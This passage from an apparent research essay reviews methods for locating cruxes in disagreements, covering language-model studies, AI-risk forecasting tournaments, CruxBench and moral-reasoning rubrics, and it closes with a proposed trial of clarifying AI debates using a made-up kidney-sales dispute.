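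The average also depends on how finely someone divides the facts. Suppose Ben supports a payment scheme only because he believes it would raise supply, that sellers would have other options, and that selling an organ isn't wrong in itself. Ana denies all three. If Ben adopted any one of her views, he would oppose the scheme as firmly as she does, so whichever view he adopts first accounts for the whole gap. Each of the three comes first in a third of the orders, so the value difference is assigned a third of the gap. But if the debater merges the two factual claims into one, that the scheme would work as intended, the value difference comes first in half of the orders and is assigned half of the gap, even though neither person's views have changed.

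It is often better to report how much disagreement would remain under each answer. If most sellers would be in serious debt, Ana and Ben would still be 0.40 apart, and if not, they would agree completely. The two calculations above differ only in whose probability they use to weight these gaps, a choice that also arises in calculating VOD. Reporting both gaps avoids that choice and gives Ana and Ben more information than a single percentage would.

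### How language models have sorted disagreements

Several recent studies have used language models to sort disagreements from text alone. The most detailed, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. Two language models independently extracted each speaker's conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation. The first three are all empirical, so the five labels cover facts, values and words.

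The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for points on which the two made incompatible claims. For each disagreement, they assessed whether resolving another one would also resolve it. If not, they counted it as a root disagreement. This resembles the stipulation test, except that a model answers instead of the speakers.

In the debate over whether AI threatens human existence, about 85% of the root disagreements in an average pair were empirical and 11% were evaluative. Evaluative disputes made up about a third of the disagreements over AI companionship, but the companionship sample was too small to show that this share was unusually high given how many of the arguments' premises were evaluative.

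One pair shows a disagreement in attitude. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, and Andrew Huberman argued that real human interaction is preferable. According to the models' analysis, Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good that people are trying to measure, without disputing the measured reductions in loneliness, so more data on loneliness wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

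These percentages count points of disagreement without weighting them by importance. Two people could disagree about nine facts and one value, settle all nine facts, and remain almost as far apart as before. The speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check whether the models had sorted the disagreements correctly.

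*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) kept an argument's premises fixed and had language models respond to it from up to three of six political worldviews, such as libertarian or communist. Its system sorts the resulting differences into conflicting values, definitions, assumptions and priorities. The priorities category is a useful addition, because Ana and Ben might both care about patients and sellers but rank them differently. The assumptions category is less useful here, because it includes both empirical and moral assumptions.

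In a trial, 52 participants rated the clarity of the system's analysis of differences 4.07 out of 5 on average. Stieger and colleagues didn't test whether the analysis was correct, and a wrong explanation can easily seem clear. Neither they nor Koçak and colleagues trained debaters by rewarding them for sorting disagreements correctly.

Other studies use simpler labels. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a model labels the main claim of each post as fact, value or policy. "Kidney sales should be legal" would be a policy claim, but we can't tell from that label whether Ana and Ben disagree about supply or about consent. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses a model to find issues in Wikipedia articles on which people disagree because of different values, priorities, interpretations or interests, and "not just factual errors". Both methods label a claim or a topic, but Chalmers's point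 about verbal disputes suggests that the kind of disagreement depends on who is disagreeing.

A model can also miss evaluative disputes because nobody asked it to look for them. Reber and colleagues prompted a model to write a debate between two forecasters and narrow their disagreement to specific factual questions. This makes sense for forecasting, but if someone used the same prompt for the kidney dispute, the model would probably list questions about supply and sellers' incomes and leave out whether selling an organ is wrong in itself.

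### When one word both describes and judges

A more basic objection is that some claims can't be sorted into facts and values at all. Philosophers including Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam have discussed "thick" concepts such as cruelty, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Splitting "cruel" into a description, "causing needless suffering", and a judgment that this is bad doesn't fully separate the two, because deciding whether suffering is needless already involves a judgment about what would justify it. A person who didn't share the concern behind the word might also be unable to predict which new cases other people would call cruel. If the objection is right, "this scheme is cruel to sellers" is neither purely empirical nor purely evaluative.

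The stipulation test can still work because it doesn't require a definition of cruelty. Chalmers's test doesn't require one either, since the restated claim only has to capture part of the original dispute. The debater can describe how the scheme recruits sellers, what they are told about the operation and how many later need treatment, and then ask whether the scheme is cruel. If Ana and Ben accept the whole description and still disagree, their disagreement isn't about those facts.

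This doesn't fully answer the objection. Whoever writes the description has to decide what to include, and that decision reflects a view about what matters. The description may also use another thick concept, such as "pressure" on sellers. So a debater should be free to say that a claim mixes description and evaluation. A reward that forced every claim into one category would encourage false precision.

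### When values influence which facts people believe

Another objection is that people's values can affect their factual beliefs, so a dispute that looks factual may come from values. Stevenson recognised that values and beliefs influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who want one more beer late at night and form convenient beliefs about when the pub closes. In the other direction, employees may start to disapprove of their chief executive after learning how much she earns.

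Dan Kahan and others have studied a form of this influence called cultural cognition, in which people tend to accept factual claims about risks when those claims fit their social group's values. Koçak and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Kahan, Peters and colleagues about the "polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy" on how people perceive the risks of climate change. If knowing more science can go along with greater disagreement, a lack of information can't fully explain the disagreement.

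Ana's dislike of payment may similarly be why she believes that it lowers supply. The stipulation test would still attribute 0.40 of her disagreement with Ben to their beliefs about supply. That figure correctly describes how their present verdicts depend on their present beliefs, but it doesn't explain why they hold those beliefs or predict how they would respond to evidence. Ana might, for example, read a good study showing that payment raises supply and not believe it.

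A debater can learn more by asking both people in advance what evidence would change their minds about supply. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes disputes in which people disagree about evidence and expertise as well as values. For example, Ana might trust only studies by doctors unconnected to the scheme, while Ben trusts the agency's own figures. Their dispute about supply would still be empirical, but neither source could settle it for both of them. They would first have to agree on whose figures to believe, or agree to accept the result of a new study before they knew it.

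## How well do people and language models find informative cruxes?

Four studies have measured how well people or language models find cruxes. All four concern forecasts about AI risk, news events or basketball games, and none includes a moral question.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would show, well before 2100, whether AI is likely to cause human extinction by then. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For some events, the 10% minimum applied assuming an earlier event had already happened, so the answers formed a branching diagram, which the researchers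 call a conditional tree.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed rules for settling them. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done any of several things to a country's population, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's VOI.

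The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. The question about elections and other restrictions captured 3.55% of the maximum possible VOI on average, while the best popular question captured 0.28%. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

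This is encouraging, but the popular questions were easy to beat. People on forecasting websites mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, not as clues about extinction. The comparison shows that asking experts for cruxes helps, but not that their cruxes are good in absolute terms. The ratings also come from only eight people, who made difficult estimates quickly. The questions start to resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters change their minds as they expected to.

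### When two camps look for a shared crux

Rosenberg and colleagues gave people who disagreed much more time to look for cruxes together. They ran the project in April and May 2023, and a journal version followed in 2025. Eleven participants, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The other eleven, who were concerned about it, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

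Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each question. The organisers then chose four for about an hour's work each.

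The groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That drop was not all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the arguments each group attributed to the other closely resembled the other group's own. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone on Earth as a reason for scepticism. But the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and some participants still felt that the other group had misunderstood them.

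The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average. That is only about 5% of their disagreement. The median answers in each group suggest why it is so little:

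| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such a finding by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 22.78% | 0.10% |

The groups disagreed sharply about whether METR would find this, but either answer would leave them more than 20 points apart. In the made-up example, Ana and Ben disagree just as sharply about whether payment lowers the supply of kidneys, but would be only 0.10 apart once they knew the answer. A good shared crux needs both disagreement about the answer and a smaller gap once the answer is known. If two people agree about how likely a crux is to be true, they can't expect its answer to bring them closer. Each person's present credence is an average of their two conditional credences, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both use the same weights, the average gap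 after learning the answer is at least as large as the gap now.

The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary of the project that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if there were, they would already disagree less. Ana and Ben's supply crux shows that this isn't always true, but it is more plausible for a dispute about 2100, because events before 2030 provide only limited evidence. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

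### What a strong crux looks like

Few questions were highly informative for both groups. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the concerned group's top choice was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. Learning the answer would give the median concerned participant 2.43% of the maximum value of information, and the median sceptic none. The sceptics' top choice was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

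Both groups therefore learned most from a question about whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. The answer to such a question can be informative without explaining why those people changed their minds. If several alignment researchers halved their estimates, a concerned participant would have good reason to worry less, but still wouldn't know what the researchers had learned.

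Two familiar questions had no value of information (VOI) for the median participant in either group: whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year, and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

Rosenberg and colleagues also identified each person's most informative question. For the median concerned participant, that question captured 5.29% of the maximum VOI. They illustrate this with someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of being true. If the crux is true, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it is false, the estimate rises to 29.7%.

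This person starts with 0.811 bits of entropy. They would have 0.335 bits left if the crux were true and 0.878 if it were false, for an expected 0.769. They therefore expect to learn 0.042 bits, or about 5% of the maximum. Even one of the best cruxes that someone found in eight weeks can have an 80% chance of moving them by less than five percentage points.

The median sceptic's best question captured 9.53% of the maximum. This corresponds to someone who puts the risk at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on the answer. Ana's made-up seller crux captured 17%, which would have been unusually good in this study. Even the study's modest figures may be too high, because each is the best of more than 30 rough estimates, and the best one tends to be partly luck.

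Participants' quick answers were sometimes very different from their slower ones. One question was whether AI would kill people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. When they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, the figures were 17% and 23%, so the event now lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it. The Forecasting Research Institute explains, in a reply to a reader of its summary of the conditional trees study, that deaths on this scale might alarm governments into acting.

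The reader had asked about the question on elections and other restrictions because the experts in that study thought extinction was more than twice as likely if such events happened. The institute warned against reading too much into the figure because only four to six experts forecast each question. Ana's answers about kidney sales could be just as unstable. She might first say that a scandal at a payment agency would turn her further against the market, and later decide that it would lead to better protection for sellers.

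Much of the disagreement about AI concerned the more distant future or how to reason about it. The two groups gave similar probabilities of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. No event before 2030 would settle how much weight such arguments deserve, and in that respect this part of the dispute resembles a moral one.

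### Scoring language models by how markets move

*CruxBench*, published in September 2026, tests whether language models can find cruxes that turn out to matter. It uses prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, rather than people's predictions of their own reactions. A contract price of 24 cents on the dollar means that bettors collectively give the event roughly a 24% chance.

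One test used 293 questions that Polymarket had already settled, with a period of up to 30 days for each. Eight language models read the same news articles from before the period, and each proposed one crux that should have an answer by the time the period ended. Another model then searched the news for the answer and the time it became known. The crux's score was the KL divergence between the average market prices in the 24 hours before and after that time. A crux scored zero if the searching model couldn't settle it.

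Market prices move constantly, so even a useless crux would usually score something. A moment chosen at random scored 0.007 bits on average, while the largest price movement in each period, identified with hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Only two others, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, did significantly better than random timing.

A market that starts at 50% would score 0.007 bits if its price moved to about 55%, 0.016 if it moved to about 57%, and 0.129 if it moved to about 71%. The best model's cruxes were therefore only slightly more informative than the ordinary flow of news. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target because it includes surprises nobody could have predicted and some random price movements.

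More capable models did better. The correlation between a model's score and its general capability, measured by an index that combines over 50 other benchmarks, was 0.90. But this correlation comes from only eight models, whose scores are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.009 to 0.023 bits) overlaps with the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model (0.005 to 0.013 bits). The researchers left out the newest models because they might have learned during training how the events turned out. If the trend holds, those models should find better cruxes than the tested models did.

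A small difference in wording can greatly change a crux's score. In October 2025, thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by the same date. On 25 October the French authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to 43%, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, so DeepSeek's crux scored only 0.002 bits.

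The two cruxes are almost the same question, but the one about arrests scored about 60 times as much as the one about charges. Traders learned more from an arrest than from the charges that followed. The score measures only what a crux adds to what people already know, so the charges would have scored much more if the traders had missed the arrests.

Scores for single cruxes also depend on luck. For a question about whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, a crux from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the weakest models, scored 0.502 bits. Claude Opus 4.6's crux, whether the group would appeal against a court ruling, scored 0.054 bits. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the crux. The researchers therefore use the scores only to compare models' averages, and don't treat a single score as the VOI of that crux.

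To test whether high-scoring cruxes are useful, three other language models forecast the main questions with and without a crux and its answer. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced these models' average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176. Those from GPT-5.4 helped much less, although it had the third-highest score. Many of its best-scoring cruxes were about public announcements, which coincided with price movements but were weaker evidence about what would eventually happen. So a crux can score well for moving beliefs without making them much more accurate.

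### Asking a model for its cruxes or watching it argue

In an October 2026 paper, Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can name its cruxes, the points its conclusions depend on, before anyone compares several of its answers to see where they differ.

Their main test used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. The method had four steps:

1. A small version of GPT-5.4 wrote nine forecasts of each game, each based on a different pair of scouting reports, one for each team.
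2. The model compared every pair of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which the two took different sides.
3. Separately, the same model read all the scouting reports, but none of the forecasts, and predicted which questions would cause disagreement.
4. Reber and colleagues drew 25 cruxes from each list. Another model estimated which ones asked the same thing, and they used these estimates to sort the cruxes into groups.

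On average, only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. To find out whether that is low, Reber and colleagues kept the groups the same but shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. Suppose two predicted cruxes form one group and two cruxes from comparing forecasts form another. Neither group contains cruxes from both lists, so the overlap is 0%. Shuffling the four labels at random would mix both groups two-thirds of the time, so the average overlap would be 67%. In the basketball test, shuffling gave an average of 39.2%.

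The overlap is therefore well below chance. Shuffling shows how much overlap to expect if both lists were drawn from the same pool of questions, so a result far below that means that the lists are about systematically different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted disagreement about whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts actually differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

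Reber and colleagues found a similar gap for 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, including a possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines. The overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. But the forecasts drew on web searches, while the model that predicted the cruxes was given only the question, so it couldn't have anticipated some of the facts in the forecasts.

Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast did better. They overlapped by 18.8% in the basketball test (25.1% after shuffling) and by 48.5% on Metaculus (44.0% after shuffling). The shuffled figures are lower than before, probably because a single forecast yields only about 12 cruxes per game and six per event, and shorter lists overlap less by chance. One forecast still wasn't enough to find every crux, since in the basketball test its cruxes matched only 28.6% of those that came from comparing the other forecasts.

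Part of the gap comes from style. Of the cruxes from comparing forecasts, 91% included a specific value, such as a number of turnovers, but only 32% of the predicted ones did. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap narrowed from 24.7 percentage points to 16.4, but only because the figure after shuffling fell. The overlap itself stayed at about 17%.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. On Metaculus, it changed by about ten points when the model predicted its cruxes a second time. Reber and colleagues chose the instructions for matching cruxes by how well the results agreed with another language model, and didn't check them against human judgments. Some of the basketball cruxes may exist only because one scouting report mentioned a fact that another left out.

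More importantly, the test counted every crux equally. A model that missed 20 trivial points but named the one that decided the forecast would have scored badly, even though it would have told a user what they most needed to know. Reber and colleagues say that weighting cruxes by VOI could fix this, but they haven't done so. They also haven't tested whether the cruxes help people make better decisions.

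### What carries over to moral questions

The interview method is the easiest to apply to moral questions, because it needs neither a market nor a correct answer. Researchers could ask people on both sides of the kidney dispute which findings would change their views. Ana, Ben and others could then give their credences conditional on each finding. The method should work for claims about supply or sellers' health, which studies could later settle. Because answers about AI risk were unstable, participants should probably have more than ten minutes for each question and a chance to revise their numbers.

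Scoring cruxes by market price doesn't work for moral questions, because no market can price whether kidney sales should be legal. People could bet on whether a country will legalise them, but a crux that moved that price might be about which party will win the next election. Researchers could instead measure how much a panel of judges change their credences after learning the answer to a crux. They would also need a baseline like random timing, such as how much the judges' credences drift when they answer the same question twice without learning anything in between. The best model's cruxes moved markets only a little more than random timing did, and a small panel could easily miss an effect of that size.

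Evaluative cruxes are harder because no event settles them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote only questions that events could settle, and *CruxBench* would give zero to a crux such as "does poverty make consent invalid?". A model trained to do well on that benchmark would probably learn to ask Ana and Ben about supply even when they disagreed about consent. Researchers can still ask Ana how she would react to an answer, but they can't wait for the answer and check whether she predicted her reaction correctly.

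The AI risk project suggests another substitute, which is to ask whether people Ana trusts will change their minds about consent. We will learn the answer in time, and it might well change her view. But it wouldn't tell Ben what her objection is, so it would do little to clarify their disagreement.

Reber and colleagues' method seems more promising for evaluative cruxes because it requires only that arguments differ. A model could write 20 separate arguments about kidney sales, each ending with a credence, and researchers could compare them in pairs. If only some arguments relied on the assumption that people own their bodies as they own property, the comparisons would reveal it as a possible crux, even if the model never mentioned it when asked directly what the dispute depends on. Researchers would have to ask for evaluative claims as well as factual ones.

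Reber and colleagues leave open how to find cruxes for open-ended requests such as reports and plans, whose answers don't end in a number to compare. The kidney question is closer to a forecast, because each argument can end with a credence or a verdict. But the method finds only points on which the model's arguments differ. If the model assumed in all 20 that people own their bodies, comparing them wouldn't reveal that assumption, even if it was the one Ana rejected. Researchers could reduce this risk by using several models or by including arguments written by people who disagree. They would then have to ask Ana and Ben whether the resulting cruxes are theirs, since a point that divides a model's arguments may not matter to either of them.

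## How can one tell whether a judge understands the disagreement better?

Finding the claims that Ana and Ben's dispute depends on is of little use if nobody learns from them. Suppose two AI systems debate kidney sales in front of Carla, a judge with no firm view who wants to know why Ana and Ben disagree. An experimenter could ask her to grade the debate, or test her before and after it to see what she learned. A debate can get high grades without teaching anyone anything, although grading is easier and more familiar than testing.

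### Grading a moral discussion

Students already compete at something close to clarifying a moral disagreement in Ethics Bowls, where two teams discuss moral cases in front of judges. According to *How Ethics Bowl Works*, from the National High School Ethics Bowl, nobody assigns the teams a side, and a team may change its mind when it hears a good point. In the college version, run by the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics, one team answers a question about a case both have read, the other team comments, and the first team replies and takes questions from the judges. The teams then swap roles for a new case.

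Each judge can give a team up to 60 points. APPE's *2025 IEB National FAQs* (2025) and the National High School Ethics Bowl's *Match Scoring Criteria* (2025) divide them differently:

| | College | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: clarity | 10 | 5 |
| Presentation: moral analysis | 10 | 5 |
| Presentation: other viewpoints | 10 | 5 |
| Commentary on the other team | 10 | 10 |
| Reply to commentary | 10 | 10 |
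| Answers to judges' questions | 10 | 20 |
| Respectful dialogue | up to 5, not counted in the total | 5 |

APPE's *Guide to Scoring* (2026), revised in August, contains several instructions that would suit AI debaters. Judges should not mark a team down because they disagree with its conclusion. A team has to show that it appreciates the merits of opposing views, not just mention them. The commenting team should separate the most pressing issues from the peripheral ones, and doesn't have to disagree with anything. Separating the issues this way is close to identifying cruxes, although it determines only part of a 10-point score.

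No published study seems to have measured how closely Ethics Bowl judges agree. The organisers expect some disagreement and have rules for handling it. At the 2025 college nationals, the team that won on the most judges' score sheets won the match. Under the Cincinnati Ethics Center's *Ohio River Valley Regional Rules* (2026), the team with the most points wins a preliminary match, and organisers break ties in the rankings by dropping each team's highest and lowest scores. Counting score sheets and adding up points can produce different winners. If three judges give one team 50, 50 and 40 and the other 48, 48 and 55, the first team wins on score sheets and the second wins on points, 151 to 140.

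### Checklists for moral reasoning

AI researchers have tried to make grading more consistent by breaking it into small yes-or-no questions. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well an AI system reasons about 1,000 moral scenarios, such as whether to force down a bad meal that a friend has cooked. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and 24% concern explaining how they interact.

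Pairs of experts agreed well on whether an answer met a given criterion, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can apply the checklist consistently, but it doesn't show that they would all have written the same checklist.

A clarification reward also needs a grade that doesn't depend on which side an argument supports. Chiu and colleagues tested for such a bias by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With so few cases, a modest bias towards one side could have gone unnoticed.

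Checklists favour long answers, which have more chances to meet each criterion, so *MoReBench* includes a second score that penalises length. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found another problem. They asked models to list criteria for a case instead of discussing it, and checked how much of the experts' list each model covered. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2%, although its ordinary answers had scored only 53.5%. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%.

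Zhu and Lazar see this as evidence that models have more moral knowledge than their answers show. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. If the small model can name nearly as many considerations as a much better one, a clarification reward that grades coverage does little to identify which model would help Carla more.

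Grades for argument quality have similar limits. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), about 400 people made 2,016 comparisons between answers to moral scenarios, and no model did significantly worse than the human writers on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model on such grades. Their judge compared arguments on 15 dimensions, including whether the premises supported the conclusion, but the model's moral judgment didn't improve.

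All of these methods grade what the speaker said rather than what the judge learned. A philosophy professor could give a debate full marks without learning anything from it. A clumsy debate could score poorly even if it showed a newcomer exactly what Ana objects to.

### Why Carla can't just say how much she understood

People are often wrong about how well they understand things, so simply asking Carla whether she now understands the disagreement better may not give an accurate answer. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how the devices work. When people rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

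Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues extended the experiment to political policies in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). After people had to explain how a policy would work, they rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. In three replications by Crawford and Ruscio (2021), with 306, 405 and 343 participants, ratings of understanding fell again, but people's positions did not become more moderate.

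The result that replicated is the relevant one here. Carla may feel sure that she understands Ana's objection until someone asks which payment schemes Ana would accept. A good debate might also make her notice how much she had missed and rate herself lower than before, even if she understood the disagreement better. It is less clear how strong the illusion is for moral views. Rozenblit and Keil found that it was weaker for facts, procedures and stories than for how things work, and understanding another person's moral outlook may be more like knowing a story than knowing how a zip works.

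Hase and Bansal (2020) give a more direct reason for caution. They tested how well people could predict an AI model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour, and found that people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

### Predicting verdicts on new cases

Hase and Bansal's method could be adapted to people. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a version called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues found that language models' explanations often failed this test, and that more plausible-sounding explanations did no better.

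Ana and Ben would take the model's place. Each says which of several payment schemes they would allow, and Carla predicts their answers for schemes that neither she nor the debaters have seen. If Carla has learned from the debate that Ana mainly objects to desperate people selling, she should predict that Ana would reject a scheme that recruits people in debt, even if it greatly increases supply.

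Even though the moral question has no right answer, predictions in this test can be checked against the verdicts Ana actually gives. The best achievable accuracy is below 100%, because people aren't perfectly consistent. If Ana gives the same verdict 90% of the time when she sees a scheme again, and is equally consistent on every scheme, even the best possible predictor would be right only about 95% of the time.

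Carla could do well on this test with a poor grasp of Ana's reasons. If every scheme with desperate sellers also has a private buyer, she might wrongly conclude that Ana dislikes private buyers and still predict every verdict correctly. The experimenter therefore has to vary these features separately. Even then, Carla may learn to predict Ana's verdicts without seeing why anyone would find her reasons convincing.

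### Stating a view so that its holders accept it

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test in 2011 that gets closer to those reasons. In his ideological Turing test, a person argues for a view they don't hold, and people who do hold it try to tell them from a real supporter. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

Brand, Brady and Stafford ran a variant with 1,200 people in the UK, 200 on each side of three topics: Covid vaccines, Brexit and veganism. Participants gave reasons for and against their own position, and people on the other side rated how much they agreed with the reasons against it. A participant passed if the raters agreed with these reasons at least as much as with reasons written by people on the raters' own side. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. Participants who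 passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

If the kidney dispute is similar, many judges would pass the test before seeing any debate, leaving little improvement to measure. The forecasters in the previous section also described each other's arguments well while still disagreeing. Carla could pass by repeating the best-known objections to organ sales without knowing which of them Ana's view depends on. A better test would ask Ana whether Carla's statement gives her main reason and what it leaves out.

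### Listing reasons on both sides

Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) developed a simpler measure, called argument repertoire. People list the reasons for their own opinion and the reasons others might have for disagreeing, and researchers count the relevant ones. In their study of online discussions during the 2000 US presidential campaign, people who took part tended to have larger repertoires.

This test is quick and works even for people who have never met anyone on the other side. But it counts a trivial reason as much as a decisive one, and a debater could raise Carla's score by giving her a long list to memorise. A total would also hide how one-sided her understanding is if she can give seven reasons for a kidney market and only one against it. An experimenter could reward knowing both sides by using the smaller of the two counts, which is one here. The smaller count still wouldn't show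 whether Carla knows which reasons matter most to Ana and Ben, so it works best alongside the prediction test.

### A small trial on kidney sales

A trial could begin with 20 pairs of people who disagree about kidney sales, as Ana and Ben do. Each person explains their view in an interview and gives verdicts on 36 payment schemes. The schemes differ in how much they increase supply, how poor the sellers are, who buys the kidneys and what medical care sellers receive afterwards. The debaters see the interviews and the verdicts on 12 of the schemes.

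The experimenter keeps back the other 24, testing judges on 12 before they read anything and on the other 12 afterwards. Half of the judges get the two sets in reverse order, in case one is harder. Every judge first reads a two-sentence description of each person's position and then makes 24 predictions per test, 12 for each member of a pair. The experimenter randomly assigns judges to read one of four texts:

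- a debate between two models told to help the reader understand why the pair disagree;
- a debate between the same models, with assigned sides and instructions to win the reader over, as they would under a win reward;
- a balanced summary of the dispute, of the same length and based on the same material;
- an article on an unrelated subject, which shows how much judges improve through practice alone.

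The summary group matters most, because if people learn just as much from a summary, there is little reason to hold a debate. Nobody has trained debaters on a clarification reward, so this trial would only test the effects of different instructions. Turning the scores into a training reward is a separate problem.

Suppose Ana allows four of the 12 schemes in each test and Ben allows eight. Someone who always guesses that Ana says no and Ben says yes gets 16 of the 24 predictions right without understanding their reasons. Carla gets 15 right before the debate and 20 afterwards. Her later score is 4 points higher than this rule's, which is half of the 8 points between the rule and a perfect score.

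The averages for the four groups might look like this:

| Judges read | Right before | Right after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying debate | 15.0 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| Debate to win | 15.1 | 17.0 | 1.9 |
| Balanced summary | 14.9 | 18.6 | 3.7 |
| Unrelated article | 15.0 | 15.6 | 0.6 |

In an invented example, individual gains have a standard deviation of 3.6 predictions and each group has 140 judges, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 0.43. The clarifying debate beats the debate to win by 2.3 predictions, which is over five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. It beats the summary by only 0.5, which could easily be chance. The trial would then give good evidence that a clarifying debate helps judges more than a debate to win, but almost no evidence that it helps them more than a summary.

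A trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 predictions. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because judges who read about the same pair tend to succeed or fail together. With only 20 pairs, a few people who are unusually easy to predict could also distort the averages.

Judges would also take the other two tests before and after reading. In one, they would write a short statement of each person's view, which that person would accept or reject. In the other, they would list reasons on both sides, which raters would score without knowing which text the judge had read. Repeating all three tests a week later would show whether judges had learned something lasting or only remembered a recent text.

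### Whether a language model can stand in for the judge

The trial needs 560 judges for a single question, and training debaters could require thousands of debates. Language model judges would be much cheaper, but they may not respond to a debate as people do.

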